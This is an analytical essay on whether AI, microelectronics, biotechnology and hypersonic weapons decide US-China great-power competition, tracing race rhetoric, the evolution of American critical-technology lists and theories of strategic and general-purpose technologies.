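# AI as a race-defining technology in great-power competition

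## The claim that a few technologies will decide who leads

Great-power competition is the long-term rivalry between the strongest states, now mainly the United States and China, with Russia third. Many officials in Washington, and some elsewhere, believe a few technologies will decide its outcome. They name artificial intelligence (AI) most often, and official lists of critical technologies also include microelectronics, biotechnology and hypersonic weapons.

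Politicians in both major American parties hold this belief. In the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the second Trump administration's AI programme, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio write that "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." They predict that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. The Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, warned on 28 January 2025 that "If America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere" (*Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*; Congressional Record, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in Washington on 8 September 2026, saying that if China "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent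 warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). He indicated that even the large American defence budget would then fail to protect the country.

Rival great powers try to outdo one another over decades in military strength, wealth and influence over the rules other states follow, usually without going to war. They measure power by comparison, so one side's gain can look like the other's loss even when both are growing richer. Technology has long been part of this competition. *The Tech High Ground* (Sullivan 2026) begins with Athens and Sparta, whose navies kept innovating against each other, and with the nearly two decades that the United States and the Soviet Union spent on a space race. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and his essay, published in *Foreign Affairs*, is the most careful recent statement of the case for competing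 with China over technology.

Calling this rivalry a race is a choice of frame, which scholars of political communication define as a way of presenting an issue that selects some facts, suggests a cause and recommends a remedy. Schumer's speech did all three. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just released a chatbot that became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store within hours. Schumer emphasized the chatbot's popularity and low cost, and likened the event to Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. He attributed it to China catching up and called on Congress to make the investments needed "for the U.S. to win".

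In *Fist House SST Testimony*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, called the comparison between DeepSeek and Sputnik "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading". Sputnik was a dramatic leap in capability, whereas DeepSeek's most impressive results matched American models from mid-2024, about eight months behind the best. Fist was still worried, because China was now giving away models close to the frontier worldwide. An inaccurate comparison can therefore still draw attention to a real problem, though perhaps not to the right remedy.

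### The four technologies

In this debate, AI mostly means large models, which are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text, images and other data and can then write, reason, code and operate other software. Training and running them takes *compute*, the processing power that advanced chips supply. Developers call the most capable models at a given time *frontier models*.

Microelectronics is the design and manufacture of those chips, which hold up to billions of tiny switches on a small piece of silicon. Chips also run telephones, cars, radar and missiles. Only a few firms can make the most advanced ones.

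Biotechnology uses living cells or their molecules to make products or change organisms. Its products include vaccines, many modern drugs and genetically modified crops, and Sullivan also counts the synthetic production of construction materials as part of the field.

Hypersonic weapons are missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course inside the atmosphere, which leaves the defender unsure of the target until late in the flight. Long-range ballistic missiles have flown that fast for decades, but mostly along an arc that a defender can predict.

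Three of these four technologies have uses across most of the economy, and the last is a weapon. People who think technology is decisive also disagree about which technologies belong on the list. Sullivan's essay singles out three families, computing, biotechnology and clean energy, and leaves out hypersonic weapons. In June 2026 Bessent, in *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent at The Economic Club*, listed seven industries, including chips, AI, shipbuilding and medicines, added that there were others, and called them "the sources of national power". Every version includes AI and chips, but the longer the list grows, the less it supports the idea that a few technologies will decide who leads.

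### Five premises and a conclusion

Officials seldom lay out the whole argument in one place. Put together from their speeches and documents, it runs like this:

1. Some technologies decide which state leads.
2. The rivalry over them is a race.
3. The rival is running the same race.
4. The state that adopts the technologies fastest wins.
5. A lead lasts, and its holder can turn it into power.

*Conclusion:* a state should go faster, hold its rival back and treat caution as a cost.

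In the passage that the White House printed at the front of its plan, President Trump speaks of breakthroughs with "the potential to reshape the global balance of power". Others make the claim without the word "potential". *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks of Indiana told a hearing that the nation leading in AI "will set the terms of the world's economy" and hold the high ground in military power. Two weeks later, according to *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026), Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that AI "has the ability to create superpowers" and compared it to the spider that bit Peter Parker. None of these statements includes a mechanism. Defending the premise requires showing how a technology developed in the laboratory leads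 to a larger economy or a stronger army, and why a rival cannot simply copy it.

**The rivalry is a race.** A race has a finish line and is decided by speed, whereas competition between two firms or two states can go on indefinitely, and the runner-up may do very well. The Action Plan takes its model from the space race, which it says "we won". The space race had a goal anyone could check, putting a person on the Moon, but the goal in AI is harder to define. Schumer called artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work, "the ultimate goal". The White House names global dominance as the goal but gives no test for when a country has achieved it.

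NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Bessent as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Some of what Chinese firms do supports his claim. On the day of his September remarks, American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American frontier models since at least late 2024. Firms would be unlikely to do this unless they wanted to catch up, but it does not show what they would do with a lead. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". That is a reason to keep pace with the United States but not a statement of intent to dominate, and Gao does not speak for the government.

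**The fastest adopter wins.** *Adoption* is the decision of one firm, army or person to use a technology, and *diffusion* is the spread of its use through an economy, a military or the world. The Action Plan argues that models and tools are available, and that the main obstacle is their slow adoption by large established organisations, with healthcare among the slowest. It also says the United States "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to keep its military preeminence, and a 2026 Pentagon memorandum turned that instruction into orders.

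A country can build the best model and use it badly, or buy a good-enough model and use it everywhere. The first country to invent may therefore not be the first to adopt, which fits poorly with talk of a race. The Plan's signatories want the United States to have the most powerful systems in the world and to lead in applying them. It is also hard to know who is ahead. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the Plan by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Vivek Chilukuri pointed out that the United States has no permanent means of comparing its progress in emerging technologies with that of its competitors. Intelligence agencies look abroad and the Commerce Department looks at home, and they rarely combine their analyses. Chilukuri welcomed the Plan's order for regular comparisons of how far the national security establishments of the United States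 and its rivals have adopted AI.

The claim that a technological lead lasts and turns into power has two parts. A lead might last but bring little power, or bring a great deal of power for only the few months before a rival catches up. Standards are the usual explanation for how a lead turns into power. If everyone else builds on a country's chips, models and technical rules, that country can shape how others trade and, if it chooses, cut them off. Bessent made this a principle of policy in his June speech, arguing that a nation that does not help write the rules of the next economy will end up answering to those that did.

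The weaker half of the claim is that the lead will last. At a Wall Street Journal event earlier in 2026, Bessent said, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over", according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. The Miami Herald reported that he put the American lead at three to six months at the same event. Both statements can be true only if a lead of a few months can settle a rivalry for good, which needs a separate argument.

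**The conclusion** has three parts, and each appears in policy. To go faster, the Action Plan would remove regulation, build data centres and open federal land for them. To hold the rival back, it calls for stricter enforcement of *export controls*, the legal limits on selling goods, software or knowledge abroad. Here, these mainly cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. The third part, that a country loses too much by being cautious, appears in many places. Vice President Vance, whom the Plan quotes, warned that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing" one of the most promising technologies in generations. Trump said in late August 2026 that public opposition to data centres risked giving China the upper hand, and companies have used the same argument to lobby against regulation.

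### The strong version and the weak version

People who accept all five premises can still mean very different things by them. In the strong version, whoever gets there first dominates all rivals for good. Theorists call a lead large enough to allow this a *decisive strategic advantage*. Bessent's "nothing else would matter" expresses this version, as does his remark on the same occasion that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins. Schumer's "everywhere" comes close. Bessent's September remarks seem to have been aimed at Americans angry about data centres near their homes, and an official who wants people to accept that construction has reason to make the stakes sound high.

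The weak version holds only that being ahead helps. Sullivan is its best advocate, partly because he rejects so much of the idea of a race. He writes that "This contest has no end date", though Americans tend to see a dash to the next innovation. By his account, Washington concentrated on breakthroughs and trusted that power would follow, while Beijing pursued production, scale and control of inputs that other economies cannot do without, such as processed rare earths and batteries. He agrees that adoption matters, and thinks the Soviet Union lost the Cold War's technological contest because it failed at adoption. He wants "high ground" rather than victory, by which he means a lasting structural advantage in four areas: the industrial base, military innovation, the digital infrastructure and standards that other countries use, and a relationship with China stable enough to prevent a race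 to the bottom. Holding it would bring "durable leverage". Losing it would mean slower growth, weaker deterrence and less freedom to answer Chinese pressure, which would harm the country but not destroy it.

Sullivan rejects the idea of a finish line but still wants export controls on advanced chips, a policy he helped to make and has an interest in defending. He disagrees with the Action Plan about caution. He argues that testing and standards will let the United States and its allies move faster, because policymakers and firms hesitate to use systems whose safety they doubt. This effect is plausible for hospitals and armies, where a failure can kill people, but less obvious for a company racing to release its next model.

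Chilukuri of CNAS also takes the weaker position. He wants the United States to extend its lead but sees a tension between announcing "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. Foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud providers, and talk of dominance gives them another reason to look elsewhere.

The choice between the two versions affects how much risk of losing the lead a government should accept. Suppose a safety test delays a new model by a month and raises the chance of losing the lead by one percentage point. If the loss would be total and permanent, almost no test is worth running unless it might prevent an equally bad accident. If the loss would mean a weaker position in trade talks and some years of slower growth, the added risk is modest, and officials can weigh it against the harm the test might prevent. Much of the disagreement over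 AI policy is about this calculation, though speeches rarely lay it out.

Officials also move between the two versions of the claim. On 10 November 2026, two months after describing a contest with no day after tomorrow, Bessent described a new dialogue with China on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release, and they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Trump, who had settled the alert system with Xi Jinping in September, said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A standing channel makes most sense if both governments expect to compete for a long time, although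 a state in a race may also want to hear about a rival's accident. That expectation fits Sullivan's picture of the contest much better than the one Bessent gave in September.

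## How AI, microelectronics, biotechnology and hypersonic weapons came to be listed together

In 2018 the Department of Defense declared that competition between states had replaced terrorism as its main concern. Its *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* listed eight technologies that would ensure the United States could "fight and win the wars of the future": advanced computing, "big data" analytics, AI, autonomy, robotics, directed energy (lasers and similar weapons), hypersonics and biotechnology. Microelectronics was not listed, and the nearest entry was advanced computing, which runs on chips. The summary also conceded that much of the new technology would come from commercial firms, so rival states and non-state groups would have access to it, and American superiority might erode.

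A *critical technology list* names the technologies a government treats as vital to its security or economy. In the United States, the Pentagon's research office keeps one for the armed forces, the White House keeps one for the whole government, and the Commerce Department keeps one to decide which exports need a licence. Officials revise these lists every few years. Microelectronics, biotechnology and hypersonic weapons have each been missing from at least one of them, but AI has not.

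### From eight entries to fourteen, and down to six

Michael Griffin took over the Pentagon's research office in early 2018 and made hypersonics his top priority. "There has to be a first, and hypersonics is my first," he told a conference ten days into the job, according to Defense News' *Hypersonics 'highest technical priority' for Pentagon R&D head* (2018). By May he had derived ten focus areas from the strategy, which appear in MITRE's *USD(R&E) Top 10 Technology Focus Areas*. Microelectronics was now on the list and biotechnology was not, so each of the Pentagon's lists that spring had three of the four technologies, but not the same three.

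All four appeared together that November in a Commerce Department request for public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) asked how to identify emerging technologies that might need new export controls, and proposed fourteen categories. Biotechnology and AI came first, according to the legal news site JD Supra, and the trade journal WorldECR (2018) showed microprocessors and hypersonics further down. This list was meant to keep technologies from leaving the country, whereas the Pentagon's lists were about what to build.

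Griffin (2019), in *Statement of Michael D Griffin*, gave a House subcommittee a list of ten priorities that included all four technologies. He attributed the priorities to the 2018 strategy, although the list in its public summary had no entry for microelectronics. He added it because the country no longer had domestically owned foundries, or chip factories, that could make state-of-the-art chips free of tampering. He wanted AI to become a more reliable partner for human operators, and hypersonic weapons to reach the forces years earlier than planned. He did not discuss biotechnology. A year later, Griffin (2020), in *Statement of Michael D Griffin*, added fifth-generation (5G) wireless networks as an eleventh priority. He also argued that biotechnology could supply rare earth elements and medicines at home, and that without American action China would become "the global biotechnology superpower".

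The White House published its first list of critical and emerging technologies in October 2020, in the *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies*. The strategy defines them as technologies that the National Security Council has judged critical, or potentially critical, to American military, intelligence and economic advantage. The list has twenty areas in alphabetical order, including AI, microelectronics and biotechnology. Hypersonic weapons have no entry of their own, though they would fit under "Advanced Conventional Weapons Technologies".

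In February 2022 the Pentagon and the White House each issued a new list that included all four technologies. The Pentagon's, *USD(R&E) Technology Vision for an Era of Competition* (Shyu, 2022), set out fourteen areas and described the use of each in a paragraph. Heidi Shyu, who had succeeded Griffin, wrote that trusted AI and autonomous systems were "imperative to dominate future conflicts". She also wrote that hypersonic weapons would shorten the time needed to strike a target and make an attack harder to predict, and that biotechnology would help with pandemics, supply costs and energy efficiency. Virtually every military and commercial system relied on microelectronics, she noted, and declining American production was a risk to both the economy and national security.

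The White House's version was the *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2022) from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. It had nineteen areas, and its stated aims were security, prosperity and democratic values. Hypersonics now had its own entry, which is odd because the word "hypersonic" refers to a speed, and the council intended to list core technologies where possible and avoid "performance characteristics". The council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024) kept all four technologies among its eighteen areas and expanded the AI entry to cover generative systems and large language models.

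Emil Michael, the second Trump administration's research chief at the Pentagon, cut Shyu's fourteen areas to six on 17 November 2025. The six are applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics (supplying troops under attack), quantum and battlefield information dominance, scaled directed energy, and scaled hypersonics. "14 priorities, in truth, means no priorities at all," he said in a video quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Research Chief Tightens List of Top Technology Priorities*. The remaining areas are narrower than before. The War Department, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, wants biomanufacturing mainly to make substitutes for critical chemicals, minerals and energetics (the materials in explosives and propellants). "Scaled" hypersonics means producing the missiles in quantity and at lower cost. Cushman observed in *DoD tightens focus on critical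 technology areas* that the six centre on uses in battle, whereas many of the fourteen also had civilian uses or were further from combat.

Microelectronics has no entry of its own among the six on the Pentagon's list. One former official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the AI entry could be read as including microelectronics, software and networks. Michael gave a different account, telling senators in May 2026 that microelectronics and space remained priorities and would get funding but were no longer at the top, according to the War Department. *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that he had earlier described the arrangement as a "pyramid hierarchy". The White House has kept microelectronics on its own list.

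The latest White House list is in the *National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026. It has fourteen areas, four fewer than in 2024, and includes all four technologies. According to CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security*, the new items include post-quantum cryptography, which protects data against future quantum computers, and hardened operating systems.

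| List | AI | Microelectronics | Biotechnology | Hypersonic weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 2018 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Griffin's ten areas, May 2018 (MITRE) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, November 2018 | Yes | As microprocessors | Yes | Yes |
| Griffin, March 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White House, October 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
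| Shyu, February 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National Science and Technology Council, February 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National Science and Technology Council, February 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| War Department, November 2025 | As applied AI | No | As biomanufacturing | Yes |
| White House, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How officials make a list

The White House and the Pentagon compile their technology lists differently, so the lists differ. For the White House's 2022 update, experts from eighteen departments, agencies and offices spent a year identifying subfields that their own organisations thought might be critical to national security, and produced a consensus list. Such a committee adds items more easily than it removes them, because every item has a supporter among its members. The National Science and Technology Council, which published the list,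 warned in both 2022 and 2024 that it "should not be interpreted as a priority list" for policy or funding.

One Pentagon undersecretary decides which technologies to list, after consulting the armed services, and the list changes with the person in the job. Griffin's successor kept most of his areas and added others, including renewable energy and advanced materials. Michael complained that the list would become endless if every new technology chief did the same. A former Pentagon technology official who liked the shorter list told Air & Space Forces Magazine that some items on the old one, such as 5G, had been hobby horses of Pentagon leaders.

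Politics also shapes the entries. The 2024 White House list had a whole area for clean energy, including batteries and renewable generation. A new administration with different views on energy then took over, and in the 2026 list the only energy area is nuclear. Batteries remained important to drones, cars and power grids over those thirty months, and they are among the Chinese strengths that worry Sullivan.

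### What a listing sets off

Listing a technology is meant to bring it money, but has not always done so. In 2019 Griffin appointed a "portfolio manager" for each priority to advise on budgets across the department. According to the former official who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine, most of these managers had "roadmaps, but not money", and some people who controlled budgets refused to follow the roadmaps. Michael has tied the list more closely to spending. He wrote to the House Armed Services Committee in May 2026 that the six areas "mandate how the Department allocates its investments, talent and leadership", and each now has one accountable official. The department's small-business research programme also matches its investments to the six, according to *Emil Michael's 6 Critical Tech Areas* (2026), an article on ExecutiveGov, a trade site that was also selling places at a defence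 conference.

The list does not show how widely funding differs among these technologies. For the 2021 budget, the Defense Department requested $3.2 billion for hypersonics, while Griffin's office sought $597 million for microelectronics, to which the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, would add $318 million. In 2026 the Army awarded a $2.7 billion contract to develop, test and produce its Dark Eagle hypersonic missile. The biomanufacturing award highlighted in ExecutiveGov's review of the year was worth $21.4 million, spread over fourteen projects. A missile going into production naturally costs more than a set of research projects, and neither award is the whole budget for its area.

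The White House list is mostly guidance. Agencies "may consult" it, in the council's words, when they plan research, compete for foreign talent or protect sensitive work from theft. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to decide which foreign experts should get an easier visa process, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The 2026 strategy goes further and calls for each agency to devote part of its research to keeping the United States ahead in the listed areas, and to increase scholarships in them. It also calls for closer vetting of federally funded research in general.

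Listing a technology has the most legal force when it is done through export law. Jones Day's *The Emerging List of "Emerging and Foundational Technologies"* (2018), a law firm's briefing, describes how two 2018 acts work together. The Export Control Reform Act told agencies to identify emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security, so that the Commerce Department could control their export. A companion act made any technology controlled this way a "critical technology" for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. Under a pilot programme, the parties to certain deals involving such a technology had to notify CFIUS. Listing a technology in an export rule can therefore subject a start-up's foreign investors to government review, even if the company has never exported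 anything.

The Treasury also runs a programme that restricts American investment in sensitive industries abroad. The 2026 strategy's examples of these industries include AI, semiconductors, hypersonics, quantum systems and supercomputers, but not biotechnology. The administration intends to extend the programme to other areas that China uses to adapt civilian technology for military use. The strategy also proposes a wider definition of critical technology for CFIUS.

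Griffin, who did as much as anyone to put the four technologies on one list, doubted this use of the list. He told Congress in 2019 that decades of export controls on aerospace had worked in the short term but failed in the long term, because both allies and adversaries had built their own industries and begun selling on the world market. Foreign manufacturers advertised satellites as free of parts covered by American arms-export rules. He feared that officials were about to repeat the mistake with microelectronics and AI, "merely changing the older 'aerospace nouns' for newer nouns". He still wanted some controls on particular items and buyers. For AI, he suggested protecting certain data sets and leaving the field itself open. Later restrictions on advanced chips went much further.

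### Lists in China, Europe and the AUKUS countries

Other governments have drawn up lists for different reasons, and few of those lists include the same four technologies. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan that China's State Council issued in 2015, covers ten sectors. Chips come under next-generation information technology, and biomedicine shares an entry with advanced medical devices. AI has no sector of its own, and the closest entry to hypersonic weapons is a general one for aerospace equipment. The other sectors include railways, ships, farm machinery and electric vehicles. The planners wanted Chinese industry to make more valuable products and depend less on foreign parts. They set a target of making 70 per cent of core components and basic materials in China by 2025.

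The newer Chinese plan is closer to the American lists but keeps the concern with dependence. The Communist Party's leadership published its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan in October 2025, and China's legislature adopted the plan in March 2026. The proposals called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. They included a separate programme to spread the use of AI across the economy, and listed quantum technology, fusion power and brain-computer interfaces among the industries of the future. These industrial lists did not include hypersonic missiles, which China already had in service. An industrial plan would hardly include them, so their absence shows little about their importance to the Chinese military.

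The European Commission recommended ten critical technology areas to member states in October 2023 and prioritized four of them: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies. The American committee had declined to set such priorities. The Commission chose the four by three published tests: how far a technology could transform other fields, the risk that a state would turn civilian work to military use, and the risk of its use to violate human rights. It also asked for joint assessments of the risk of the four technologies leaking abroad. Europe's top four includes quantum technologies where the American grouping has hypersonic weapons, and hypersonics appears on the European list only as an example under space and propulsion.

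AUKUS, the security pact that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed in 2021, is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its second part covers joint work on advanced capabilities: undersea systems, quantum technologies, AI and autonomy, cyber, hypersonic and counter-hypersonic weapons, and electronic warfare. The list omits chips and biotechnology. The allies want to field equipment together, so they have little reason to list an industry in which none of them dominates manufacturing.

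All the recent lists include AI, but none of these foreign documents gives each of the four technologies a separate entry. The four are grouped together mainly in Washington, where economic and military planners use the same list.

### What the grouping hides

The four technologies are different kinds of thing. Hypersonic missiles are a class of weapon, chips are an industrial input, biotechnology is a scientific field with many loosely related products, and AI is a general method that many fields can use. A country leads in missiles if it has more or better ones in service, or a better defence against the enemy's. Leadership in chips depends on factories and the firms that equip them, and the leading country can refuse to sell. A country may be first in gene editing, a part of biotechnology, and well behind in producing ordinary medicines. A single ranking of "who is ahead in critical technologies"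 combines these as though they could all be measured in the same unit.

Shyu's memo comes closest to acknowledging the problem with listing these technologies together. It sorted its fourteen areas into three groups because the Pentagon had to handle them differently. Biotechnology was a "seed area", an early field in which the government should start research. In AI and microelectronics, commercial firms were already active, and the military should adopt what they made. Hypersonics was specific to defence, so the Pentagon would have to develop it itself. The memo also placed the whole effort in "a global race for technological advantage" but recommended that the military avoid "symmetric arms races", which means that it might be better to counter some of the listed technologies by other means than to match them.

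There is also little agreement on which technology matters most. Under the 2020 White House strategy, the United States would lead in the "highest-priority" areas, be a peer of its allies in others, and only manage risks in the rest, but the strategy did not assign any of its twenty areas to these levels. When Pentagon officials ranked technologies, the order changed quickly. Hypersonics was first in 2018. By June 2020 "our No. 1 priority, frankly, right now is microelectronics", said Mark Lewis, then the Pentagon's director for modernisation, in the National Defense Industrial Association's *Pentagon Reshuffles R&D Priorities* (2020). Five years later, microelectronics was off the top list and hypersonics was still on it. Lewis attributed the 2020 change to good progress on hypersonics. That is a sensible reason to move money, but it means an official's first priority may be the technology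 in the most trouble rather than the one most likely to decide a war.

The council's standard in 2022 and 2024 was that a technology be "potentially significant" to national security, and in 2026 the wording became "are or may become critically important". Many technologies can meet either standard without deciding which state leads. An official who cites a list as evidence that AI or biotechnology will settle the rivalry is claiming more than its drafters did.

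### The argument from convergence

Defenders of the grouping reply that the technologies should be considered together because they work together. Griffin told Congress in 2020 that his eleven priorities overlapped and complemented one another, and would together "create a more lethal future force". The 2020 White House strategy argued more generally that no single technology would ensure leadership and that many breakthroughs came where two or more fields met. It concluded that the government needed one approach for all the technologies. The 2026 strategy also describes technologies that "converge", creating both economic promise and security risks.

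The entries themselves are good evidence that these technologies are connected. The 2026 list puts specialised AI chips under semiconductors and the use of AI to design new materials under manufacturing. Its biotechnology entry includes protein design and computational modelling, which now rely heavily on AI. The Pentagon also hopes to make propellant ingredients with microbes, which would link biotechnology to missiles. A shared office is useful because the technologies have needs in common, so an agency that funds chips for radar can share its results with one that funds chips for satellites.

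AI, modern biotechnology and hypersonic missiles all need chips, and AI helps engineers design chips, proteins and perhaps missiles, but very little in the other three fields depends on hypersonic missiles. Work on heat-resistant materials may find other uses, but a country could give up the missiles and still lead in the other three. Convergence is a reason to group AI, chips and biotechnology, but it does much less to explain why a weapon is listed with them. The simplest explanation is that China and Russia were building hypersonic weapons when American officials began to write the lists.

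The argument also doesn't settle whether the list should include a technology that supports all the others. The former official who approved of Michael's cuts said that most of the deleted items were "enablers" of the six that remained, too broad to need the research chief's constant attention. On that view, microelectronics should have a lower priority because it is a means to other technologies. Shyu had listed it for nearly the same reason, that almost every system relies on it. Both are defensible ways to run a research office. Michael's approach suits someone who wants weapons in the field within a few years and expects private firms to supply the chips, while Shyu's makes more sense to someone worried that the supply may fail.

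Convergence, taken far enough, undermines the claim that only a few technologies count. If breakthroughs come where fields meet, the field that matters alongside AI might be materials science, mathematics or power engineering, and nobody can know in advance which fields belong on the list. The 2020 strategy's statement that no single technology would ensure leadership is also hard to reconcile with Bessent's view, six years later, that nothing else would matter if China pulled away in AI.

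## What makes a technology decisive

A technology is decisive in a rivalry if a change in who has it, or in who uses it widely, would change which state leads, and if the losing state could not soon reverse the result by copying the technology or finding a substitute. Being on a list of critical technologies is not enough. The second condition matters because a lead that lasts a year has little effect on a rivalry that lasts decades. The scale of the contest also matters, since a technology can help win a battle without deciding the war. English longbows did much to win the battle of Agincourt in 1415, but England lost the Hundred Years War.

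People often use *important*, *dual-use*, *disruptive* and *strategic* as though they meant *decisive*, but a technology can be all four without changing the ranking of states. An important technology is very useful, even if everyone has it. Antibiotics save many soldiers, but they don't make one great power's army stronger than another's. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, however minor. A disruptive technology upsets established ways of working or fighting, whoever benefits. A strategic technology gives a government good reason to manage it rather than leave it to the market.

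Whether a technology is decisive also depends on what it is supposed to decide. Medzini (2024), in *The Determining Elements of the New Great Power Competition*, calls technological superiority the new indicator of national strength but describes the effect of emerging technologies on warfare as evolutionary. These views are compatible because technology can give a state power in ways that have little to do with battle.

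### Three routes from a technology to power

A new weapon can change who wins battles. This is the most direct way for a technology to increase a country's power, and the one that enemies work hardest to counter. In June 2022 the United States gave Ukraine HIMARS, mobile launchers whose long-range rockets steer by satellite signals. Just over a year later, the political scientist Stephen Biddle wrote in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023) that Russian forces were routinely jamming the signals and that the rockets had become far less accurate.

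A state can also control an input that others cannot do without. Advanced chips are the leading example today. The state gains power by threatening to withhold the input, which requires few competing suppliers, no good substitute, and customers who would take years to build their own supply. Carrying out the threat tends to exhaust that power, because customers immediately start looking for other sources. They may also respond with force. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil until it cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, and Japan went to war that December partly to seize the oilfields of Southeast Asia.

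The slowest way for a technology to become decisive is by changing the whole economy, as *general-purpose technologies* such as electricity do. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) takes three criteria for these technologies from economics: they must have great room for improvement, they must have many different uses in many industries, and their benefits must depend on changes in other technologies around them. Nearly every industry uses screws, but they don't qualify because they only fasten things. Aircraft engines are dual-use and keep improving, but have too few uses. Electricity meets all three criteria, and its history shows why the last one matters. Factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit.

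Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology strengthens armed forces through its many applications and by raising the output of the industry that supplies them, and that the largest effects take decades. Electricity gave navies searchlights, wireless and guns that one officer could fire at the same time. Countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology benefit most. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and its forces could not make full use of the countermeasures.

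Other scholars expect the opposite. Daniel Drezner has argued that general-purpose technologies narrow the gap between states, because private firms develop them and they spread quickly. Michael Horowitz described a similar possibility for AI, but noted that the cost of compute might keep the best systems out of most countries' reach. Ding and Dafoe reply that an army can buy electric generators without electrifying its operations. The disagreement is about how states use a technology rather than who invents it. Ding's later theory of diffusion and Horowitz's work on adoption capacity both address this question of use.

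People who call AI decisive draw on all three routes, often in the same speech, though the routes work at very different speeds. A lead of a few months might matter on a battlefield, but it would make little difference if the main benefits took thirty years to arrive.

### When an asset is strategic

Ding and Dafoe also proposed a theory of strategic assets, first circulated in 2020. They object that people often call an asset "strategic" to promote their own agendas, and they define the term more strictly. An asset is strategic to the degree that it is important, meaning it has large economic or military value; that it has *externalities*, effects on others that buyers and sellers do not price; and that those effects fall along national lines, so that one country gains at a rival's expense. The three factors multiply. Wheat matters more to a country than almost any machine, but many countries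 sell it and farmers grow it without much encouragement, so in ordinary times it scores low.

The theory covers three kinds of externality:

- **Cumulative.** High entry costs and accumulated experience let early leaders pull further ahead, but a single firm may not invest enough to get there. Jet engines are an example, and Ding and Dafoe examine a British one from the 1950s, the Avon.
- **Infrastructure.** The asset helps many other industries or the armed forces as a whole, and its supplier collects only part of the gain, as with electricity.
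- **Dependency.** A few foreign suppliers could cut the asset off. Each company that buys from the cheapest of them makes a sensible choice, but together the companies leave their country exposed.

The illustrative scores below range from 0 to 3 and do not come from Ding and Dafoe. A vaccine platform is a method, such as messenger RNA, that a manufacturer can reuse against a new disease by changing one ingredient. A glide missile is a hypersonic weapon that a rocket carries to high altitude and releases to glide to its target.

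| Asset | Importance | Externalities | Along national lines | Product | Main logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | Infrastructure |
| Advanced chips | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 | Dependency |
| Vaccine platform | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | Infrastructure |
| Glide missile | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Cumulative |

AI scores low on the national factor because developers sell their models abroad and some give them away. If a government could keep the best models and their benefits at home, that score would rise to 3 and the product to 27, the highest in the table. Much of the argument over AI's strategic importance is therefore about how far the models and their benefits spread to other countries. Chips score high on this factor because few firms can make the best ones and governments can stop their export.

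The vaccine platform and the missile tie for opposite reasons. A vaccine also protects people who didn't buy it, including foreigners. A missile benefits only the country that owns it, but the government is the only buyer and already considers those benefits when it decides how many to order.

A high strategic score gives a government reason to act, but it does not predict which state will lead. Japan dominated the memory chip market in the late 1980s, during a technological rivalry with the United States that Ding and Dafoe also examine. Memory chips were strategic by any reasonable scoring, yet Japan did not overtake the United States.

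### The removal test

Calling a technology decisive implies that events would have gone differently without it. Economic historians can check such claims by comparing the technology with the next best alternative. In 1964 Robert Fogel estimated how much American railways had saved the country compared with moving the same goods by other means. He concluded that the railway "did not make an overwhelming contribution to the production potential of the economy". Canals, rivers and wagons would have carried much of the freight.

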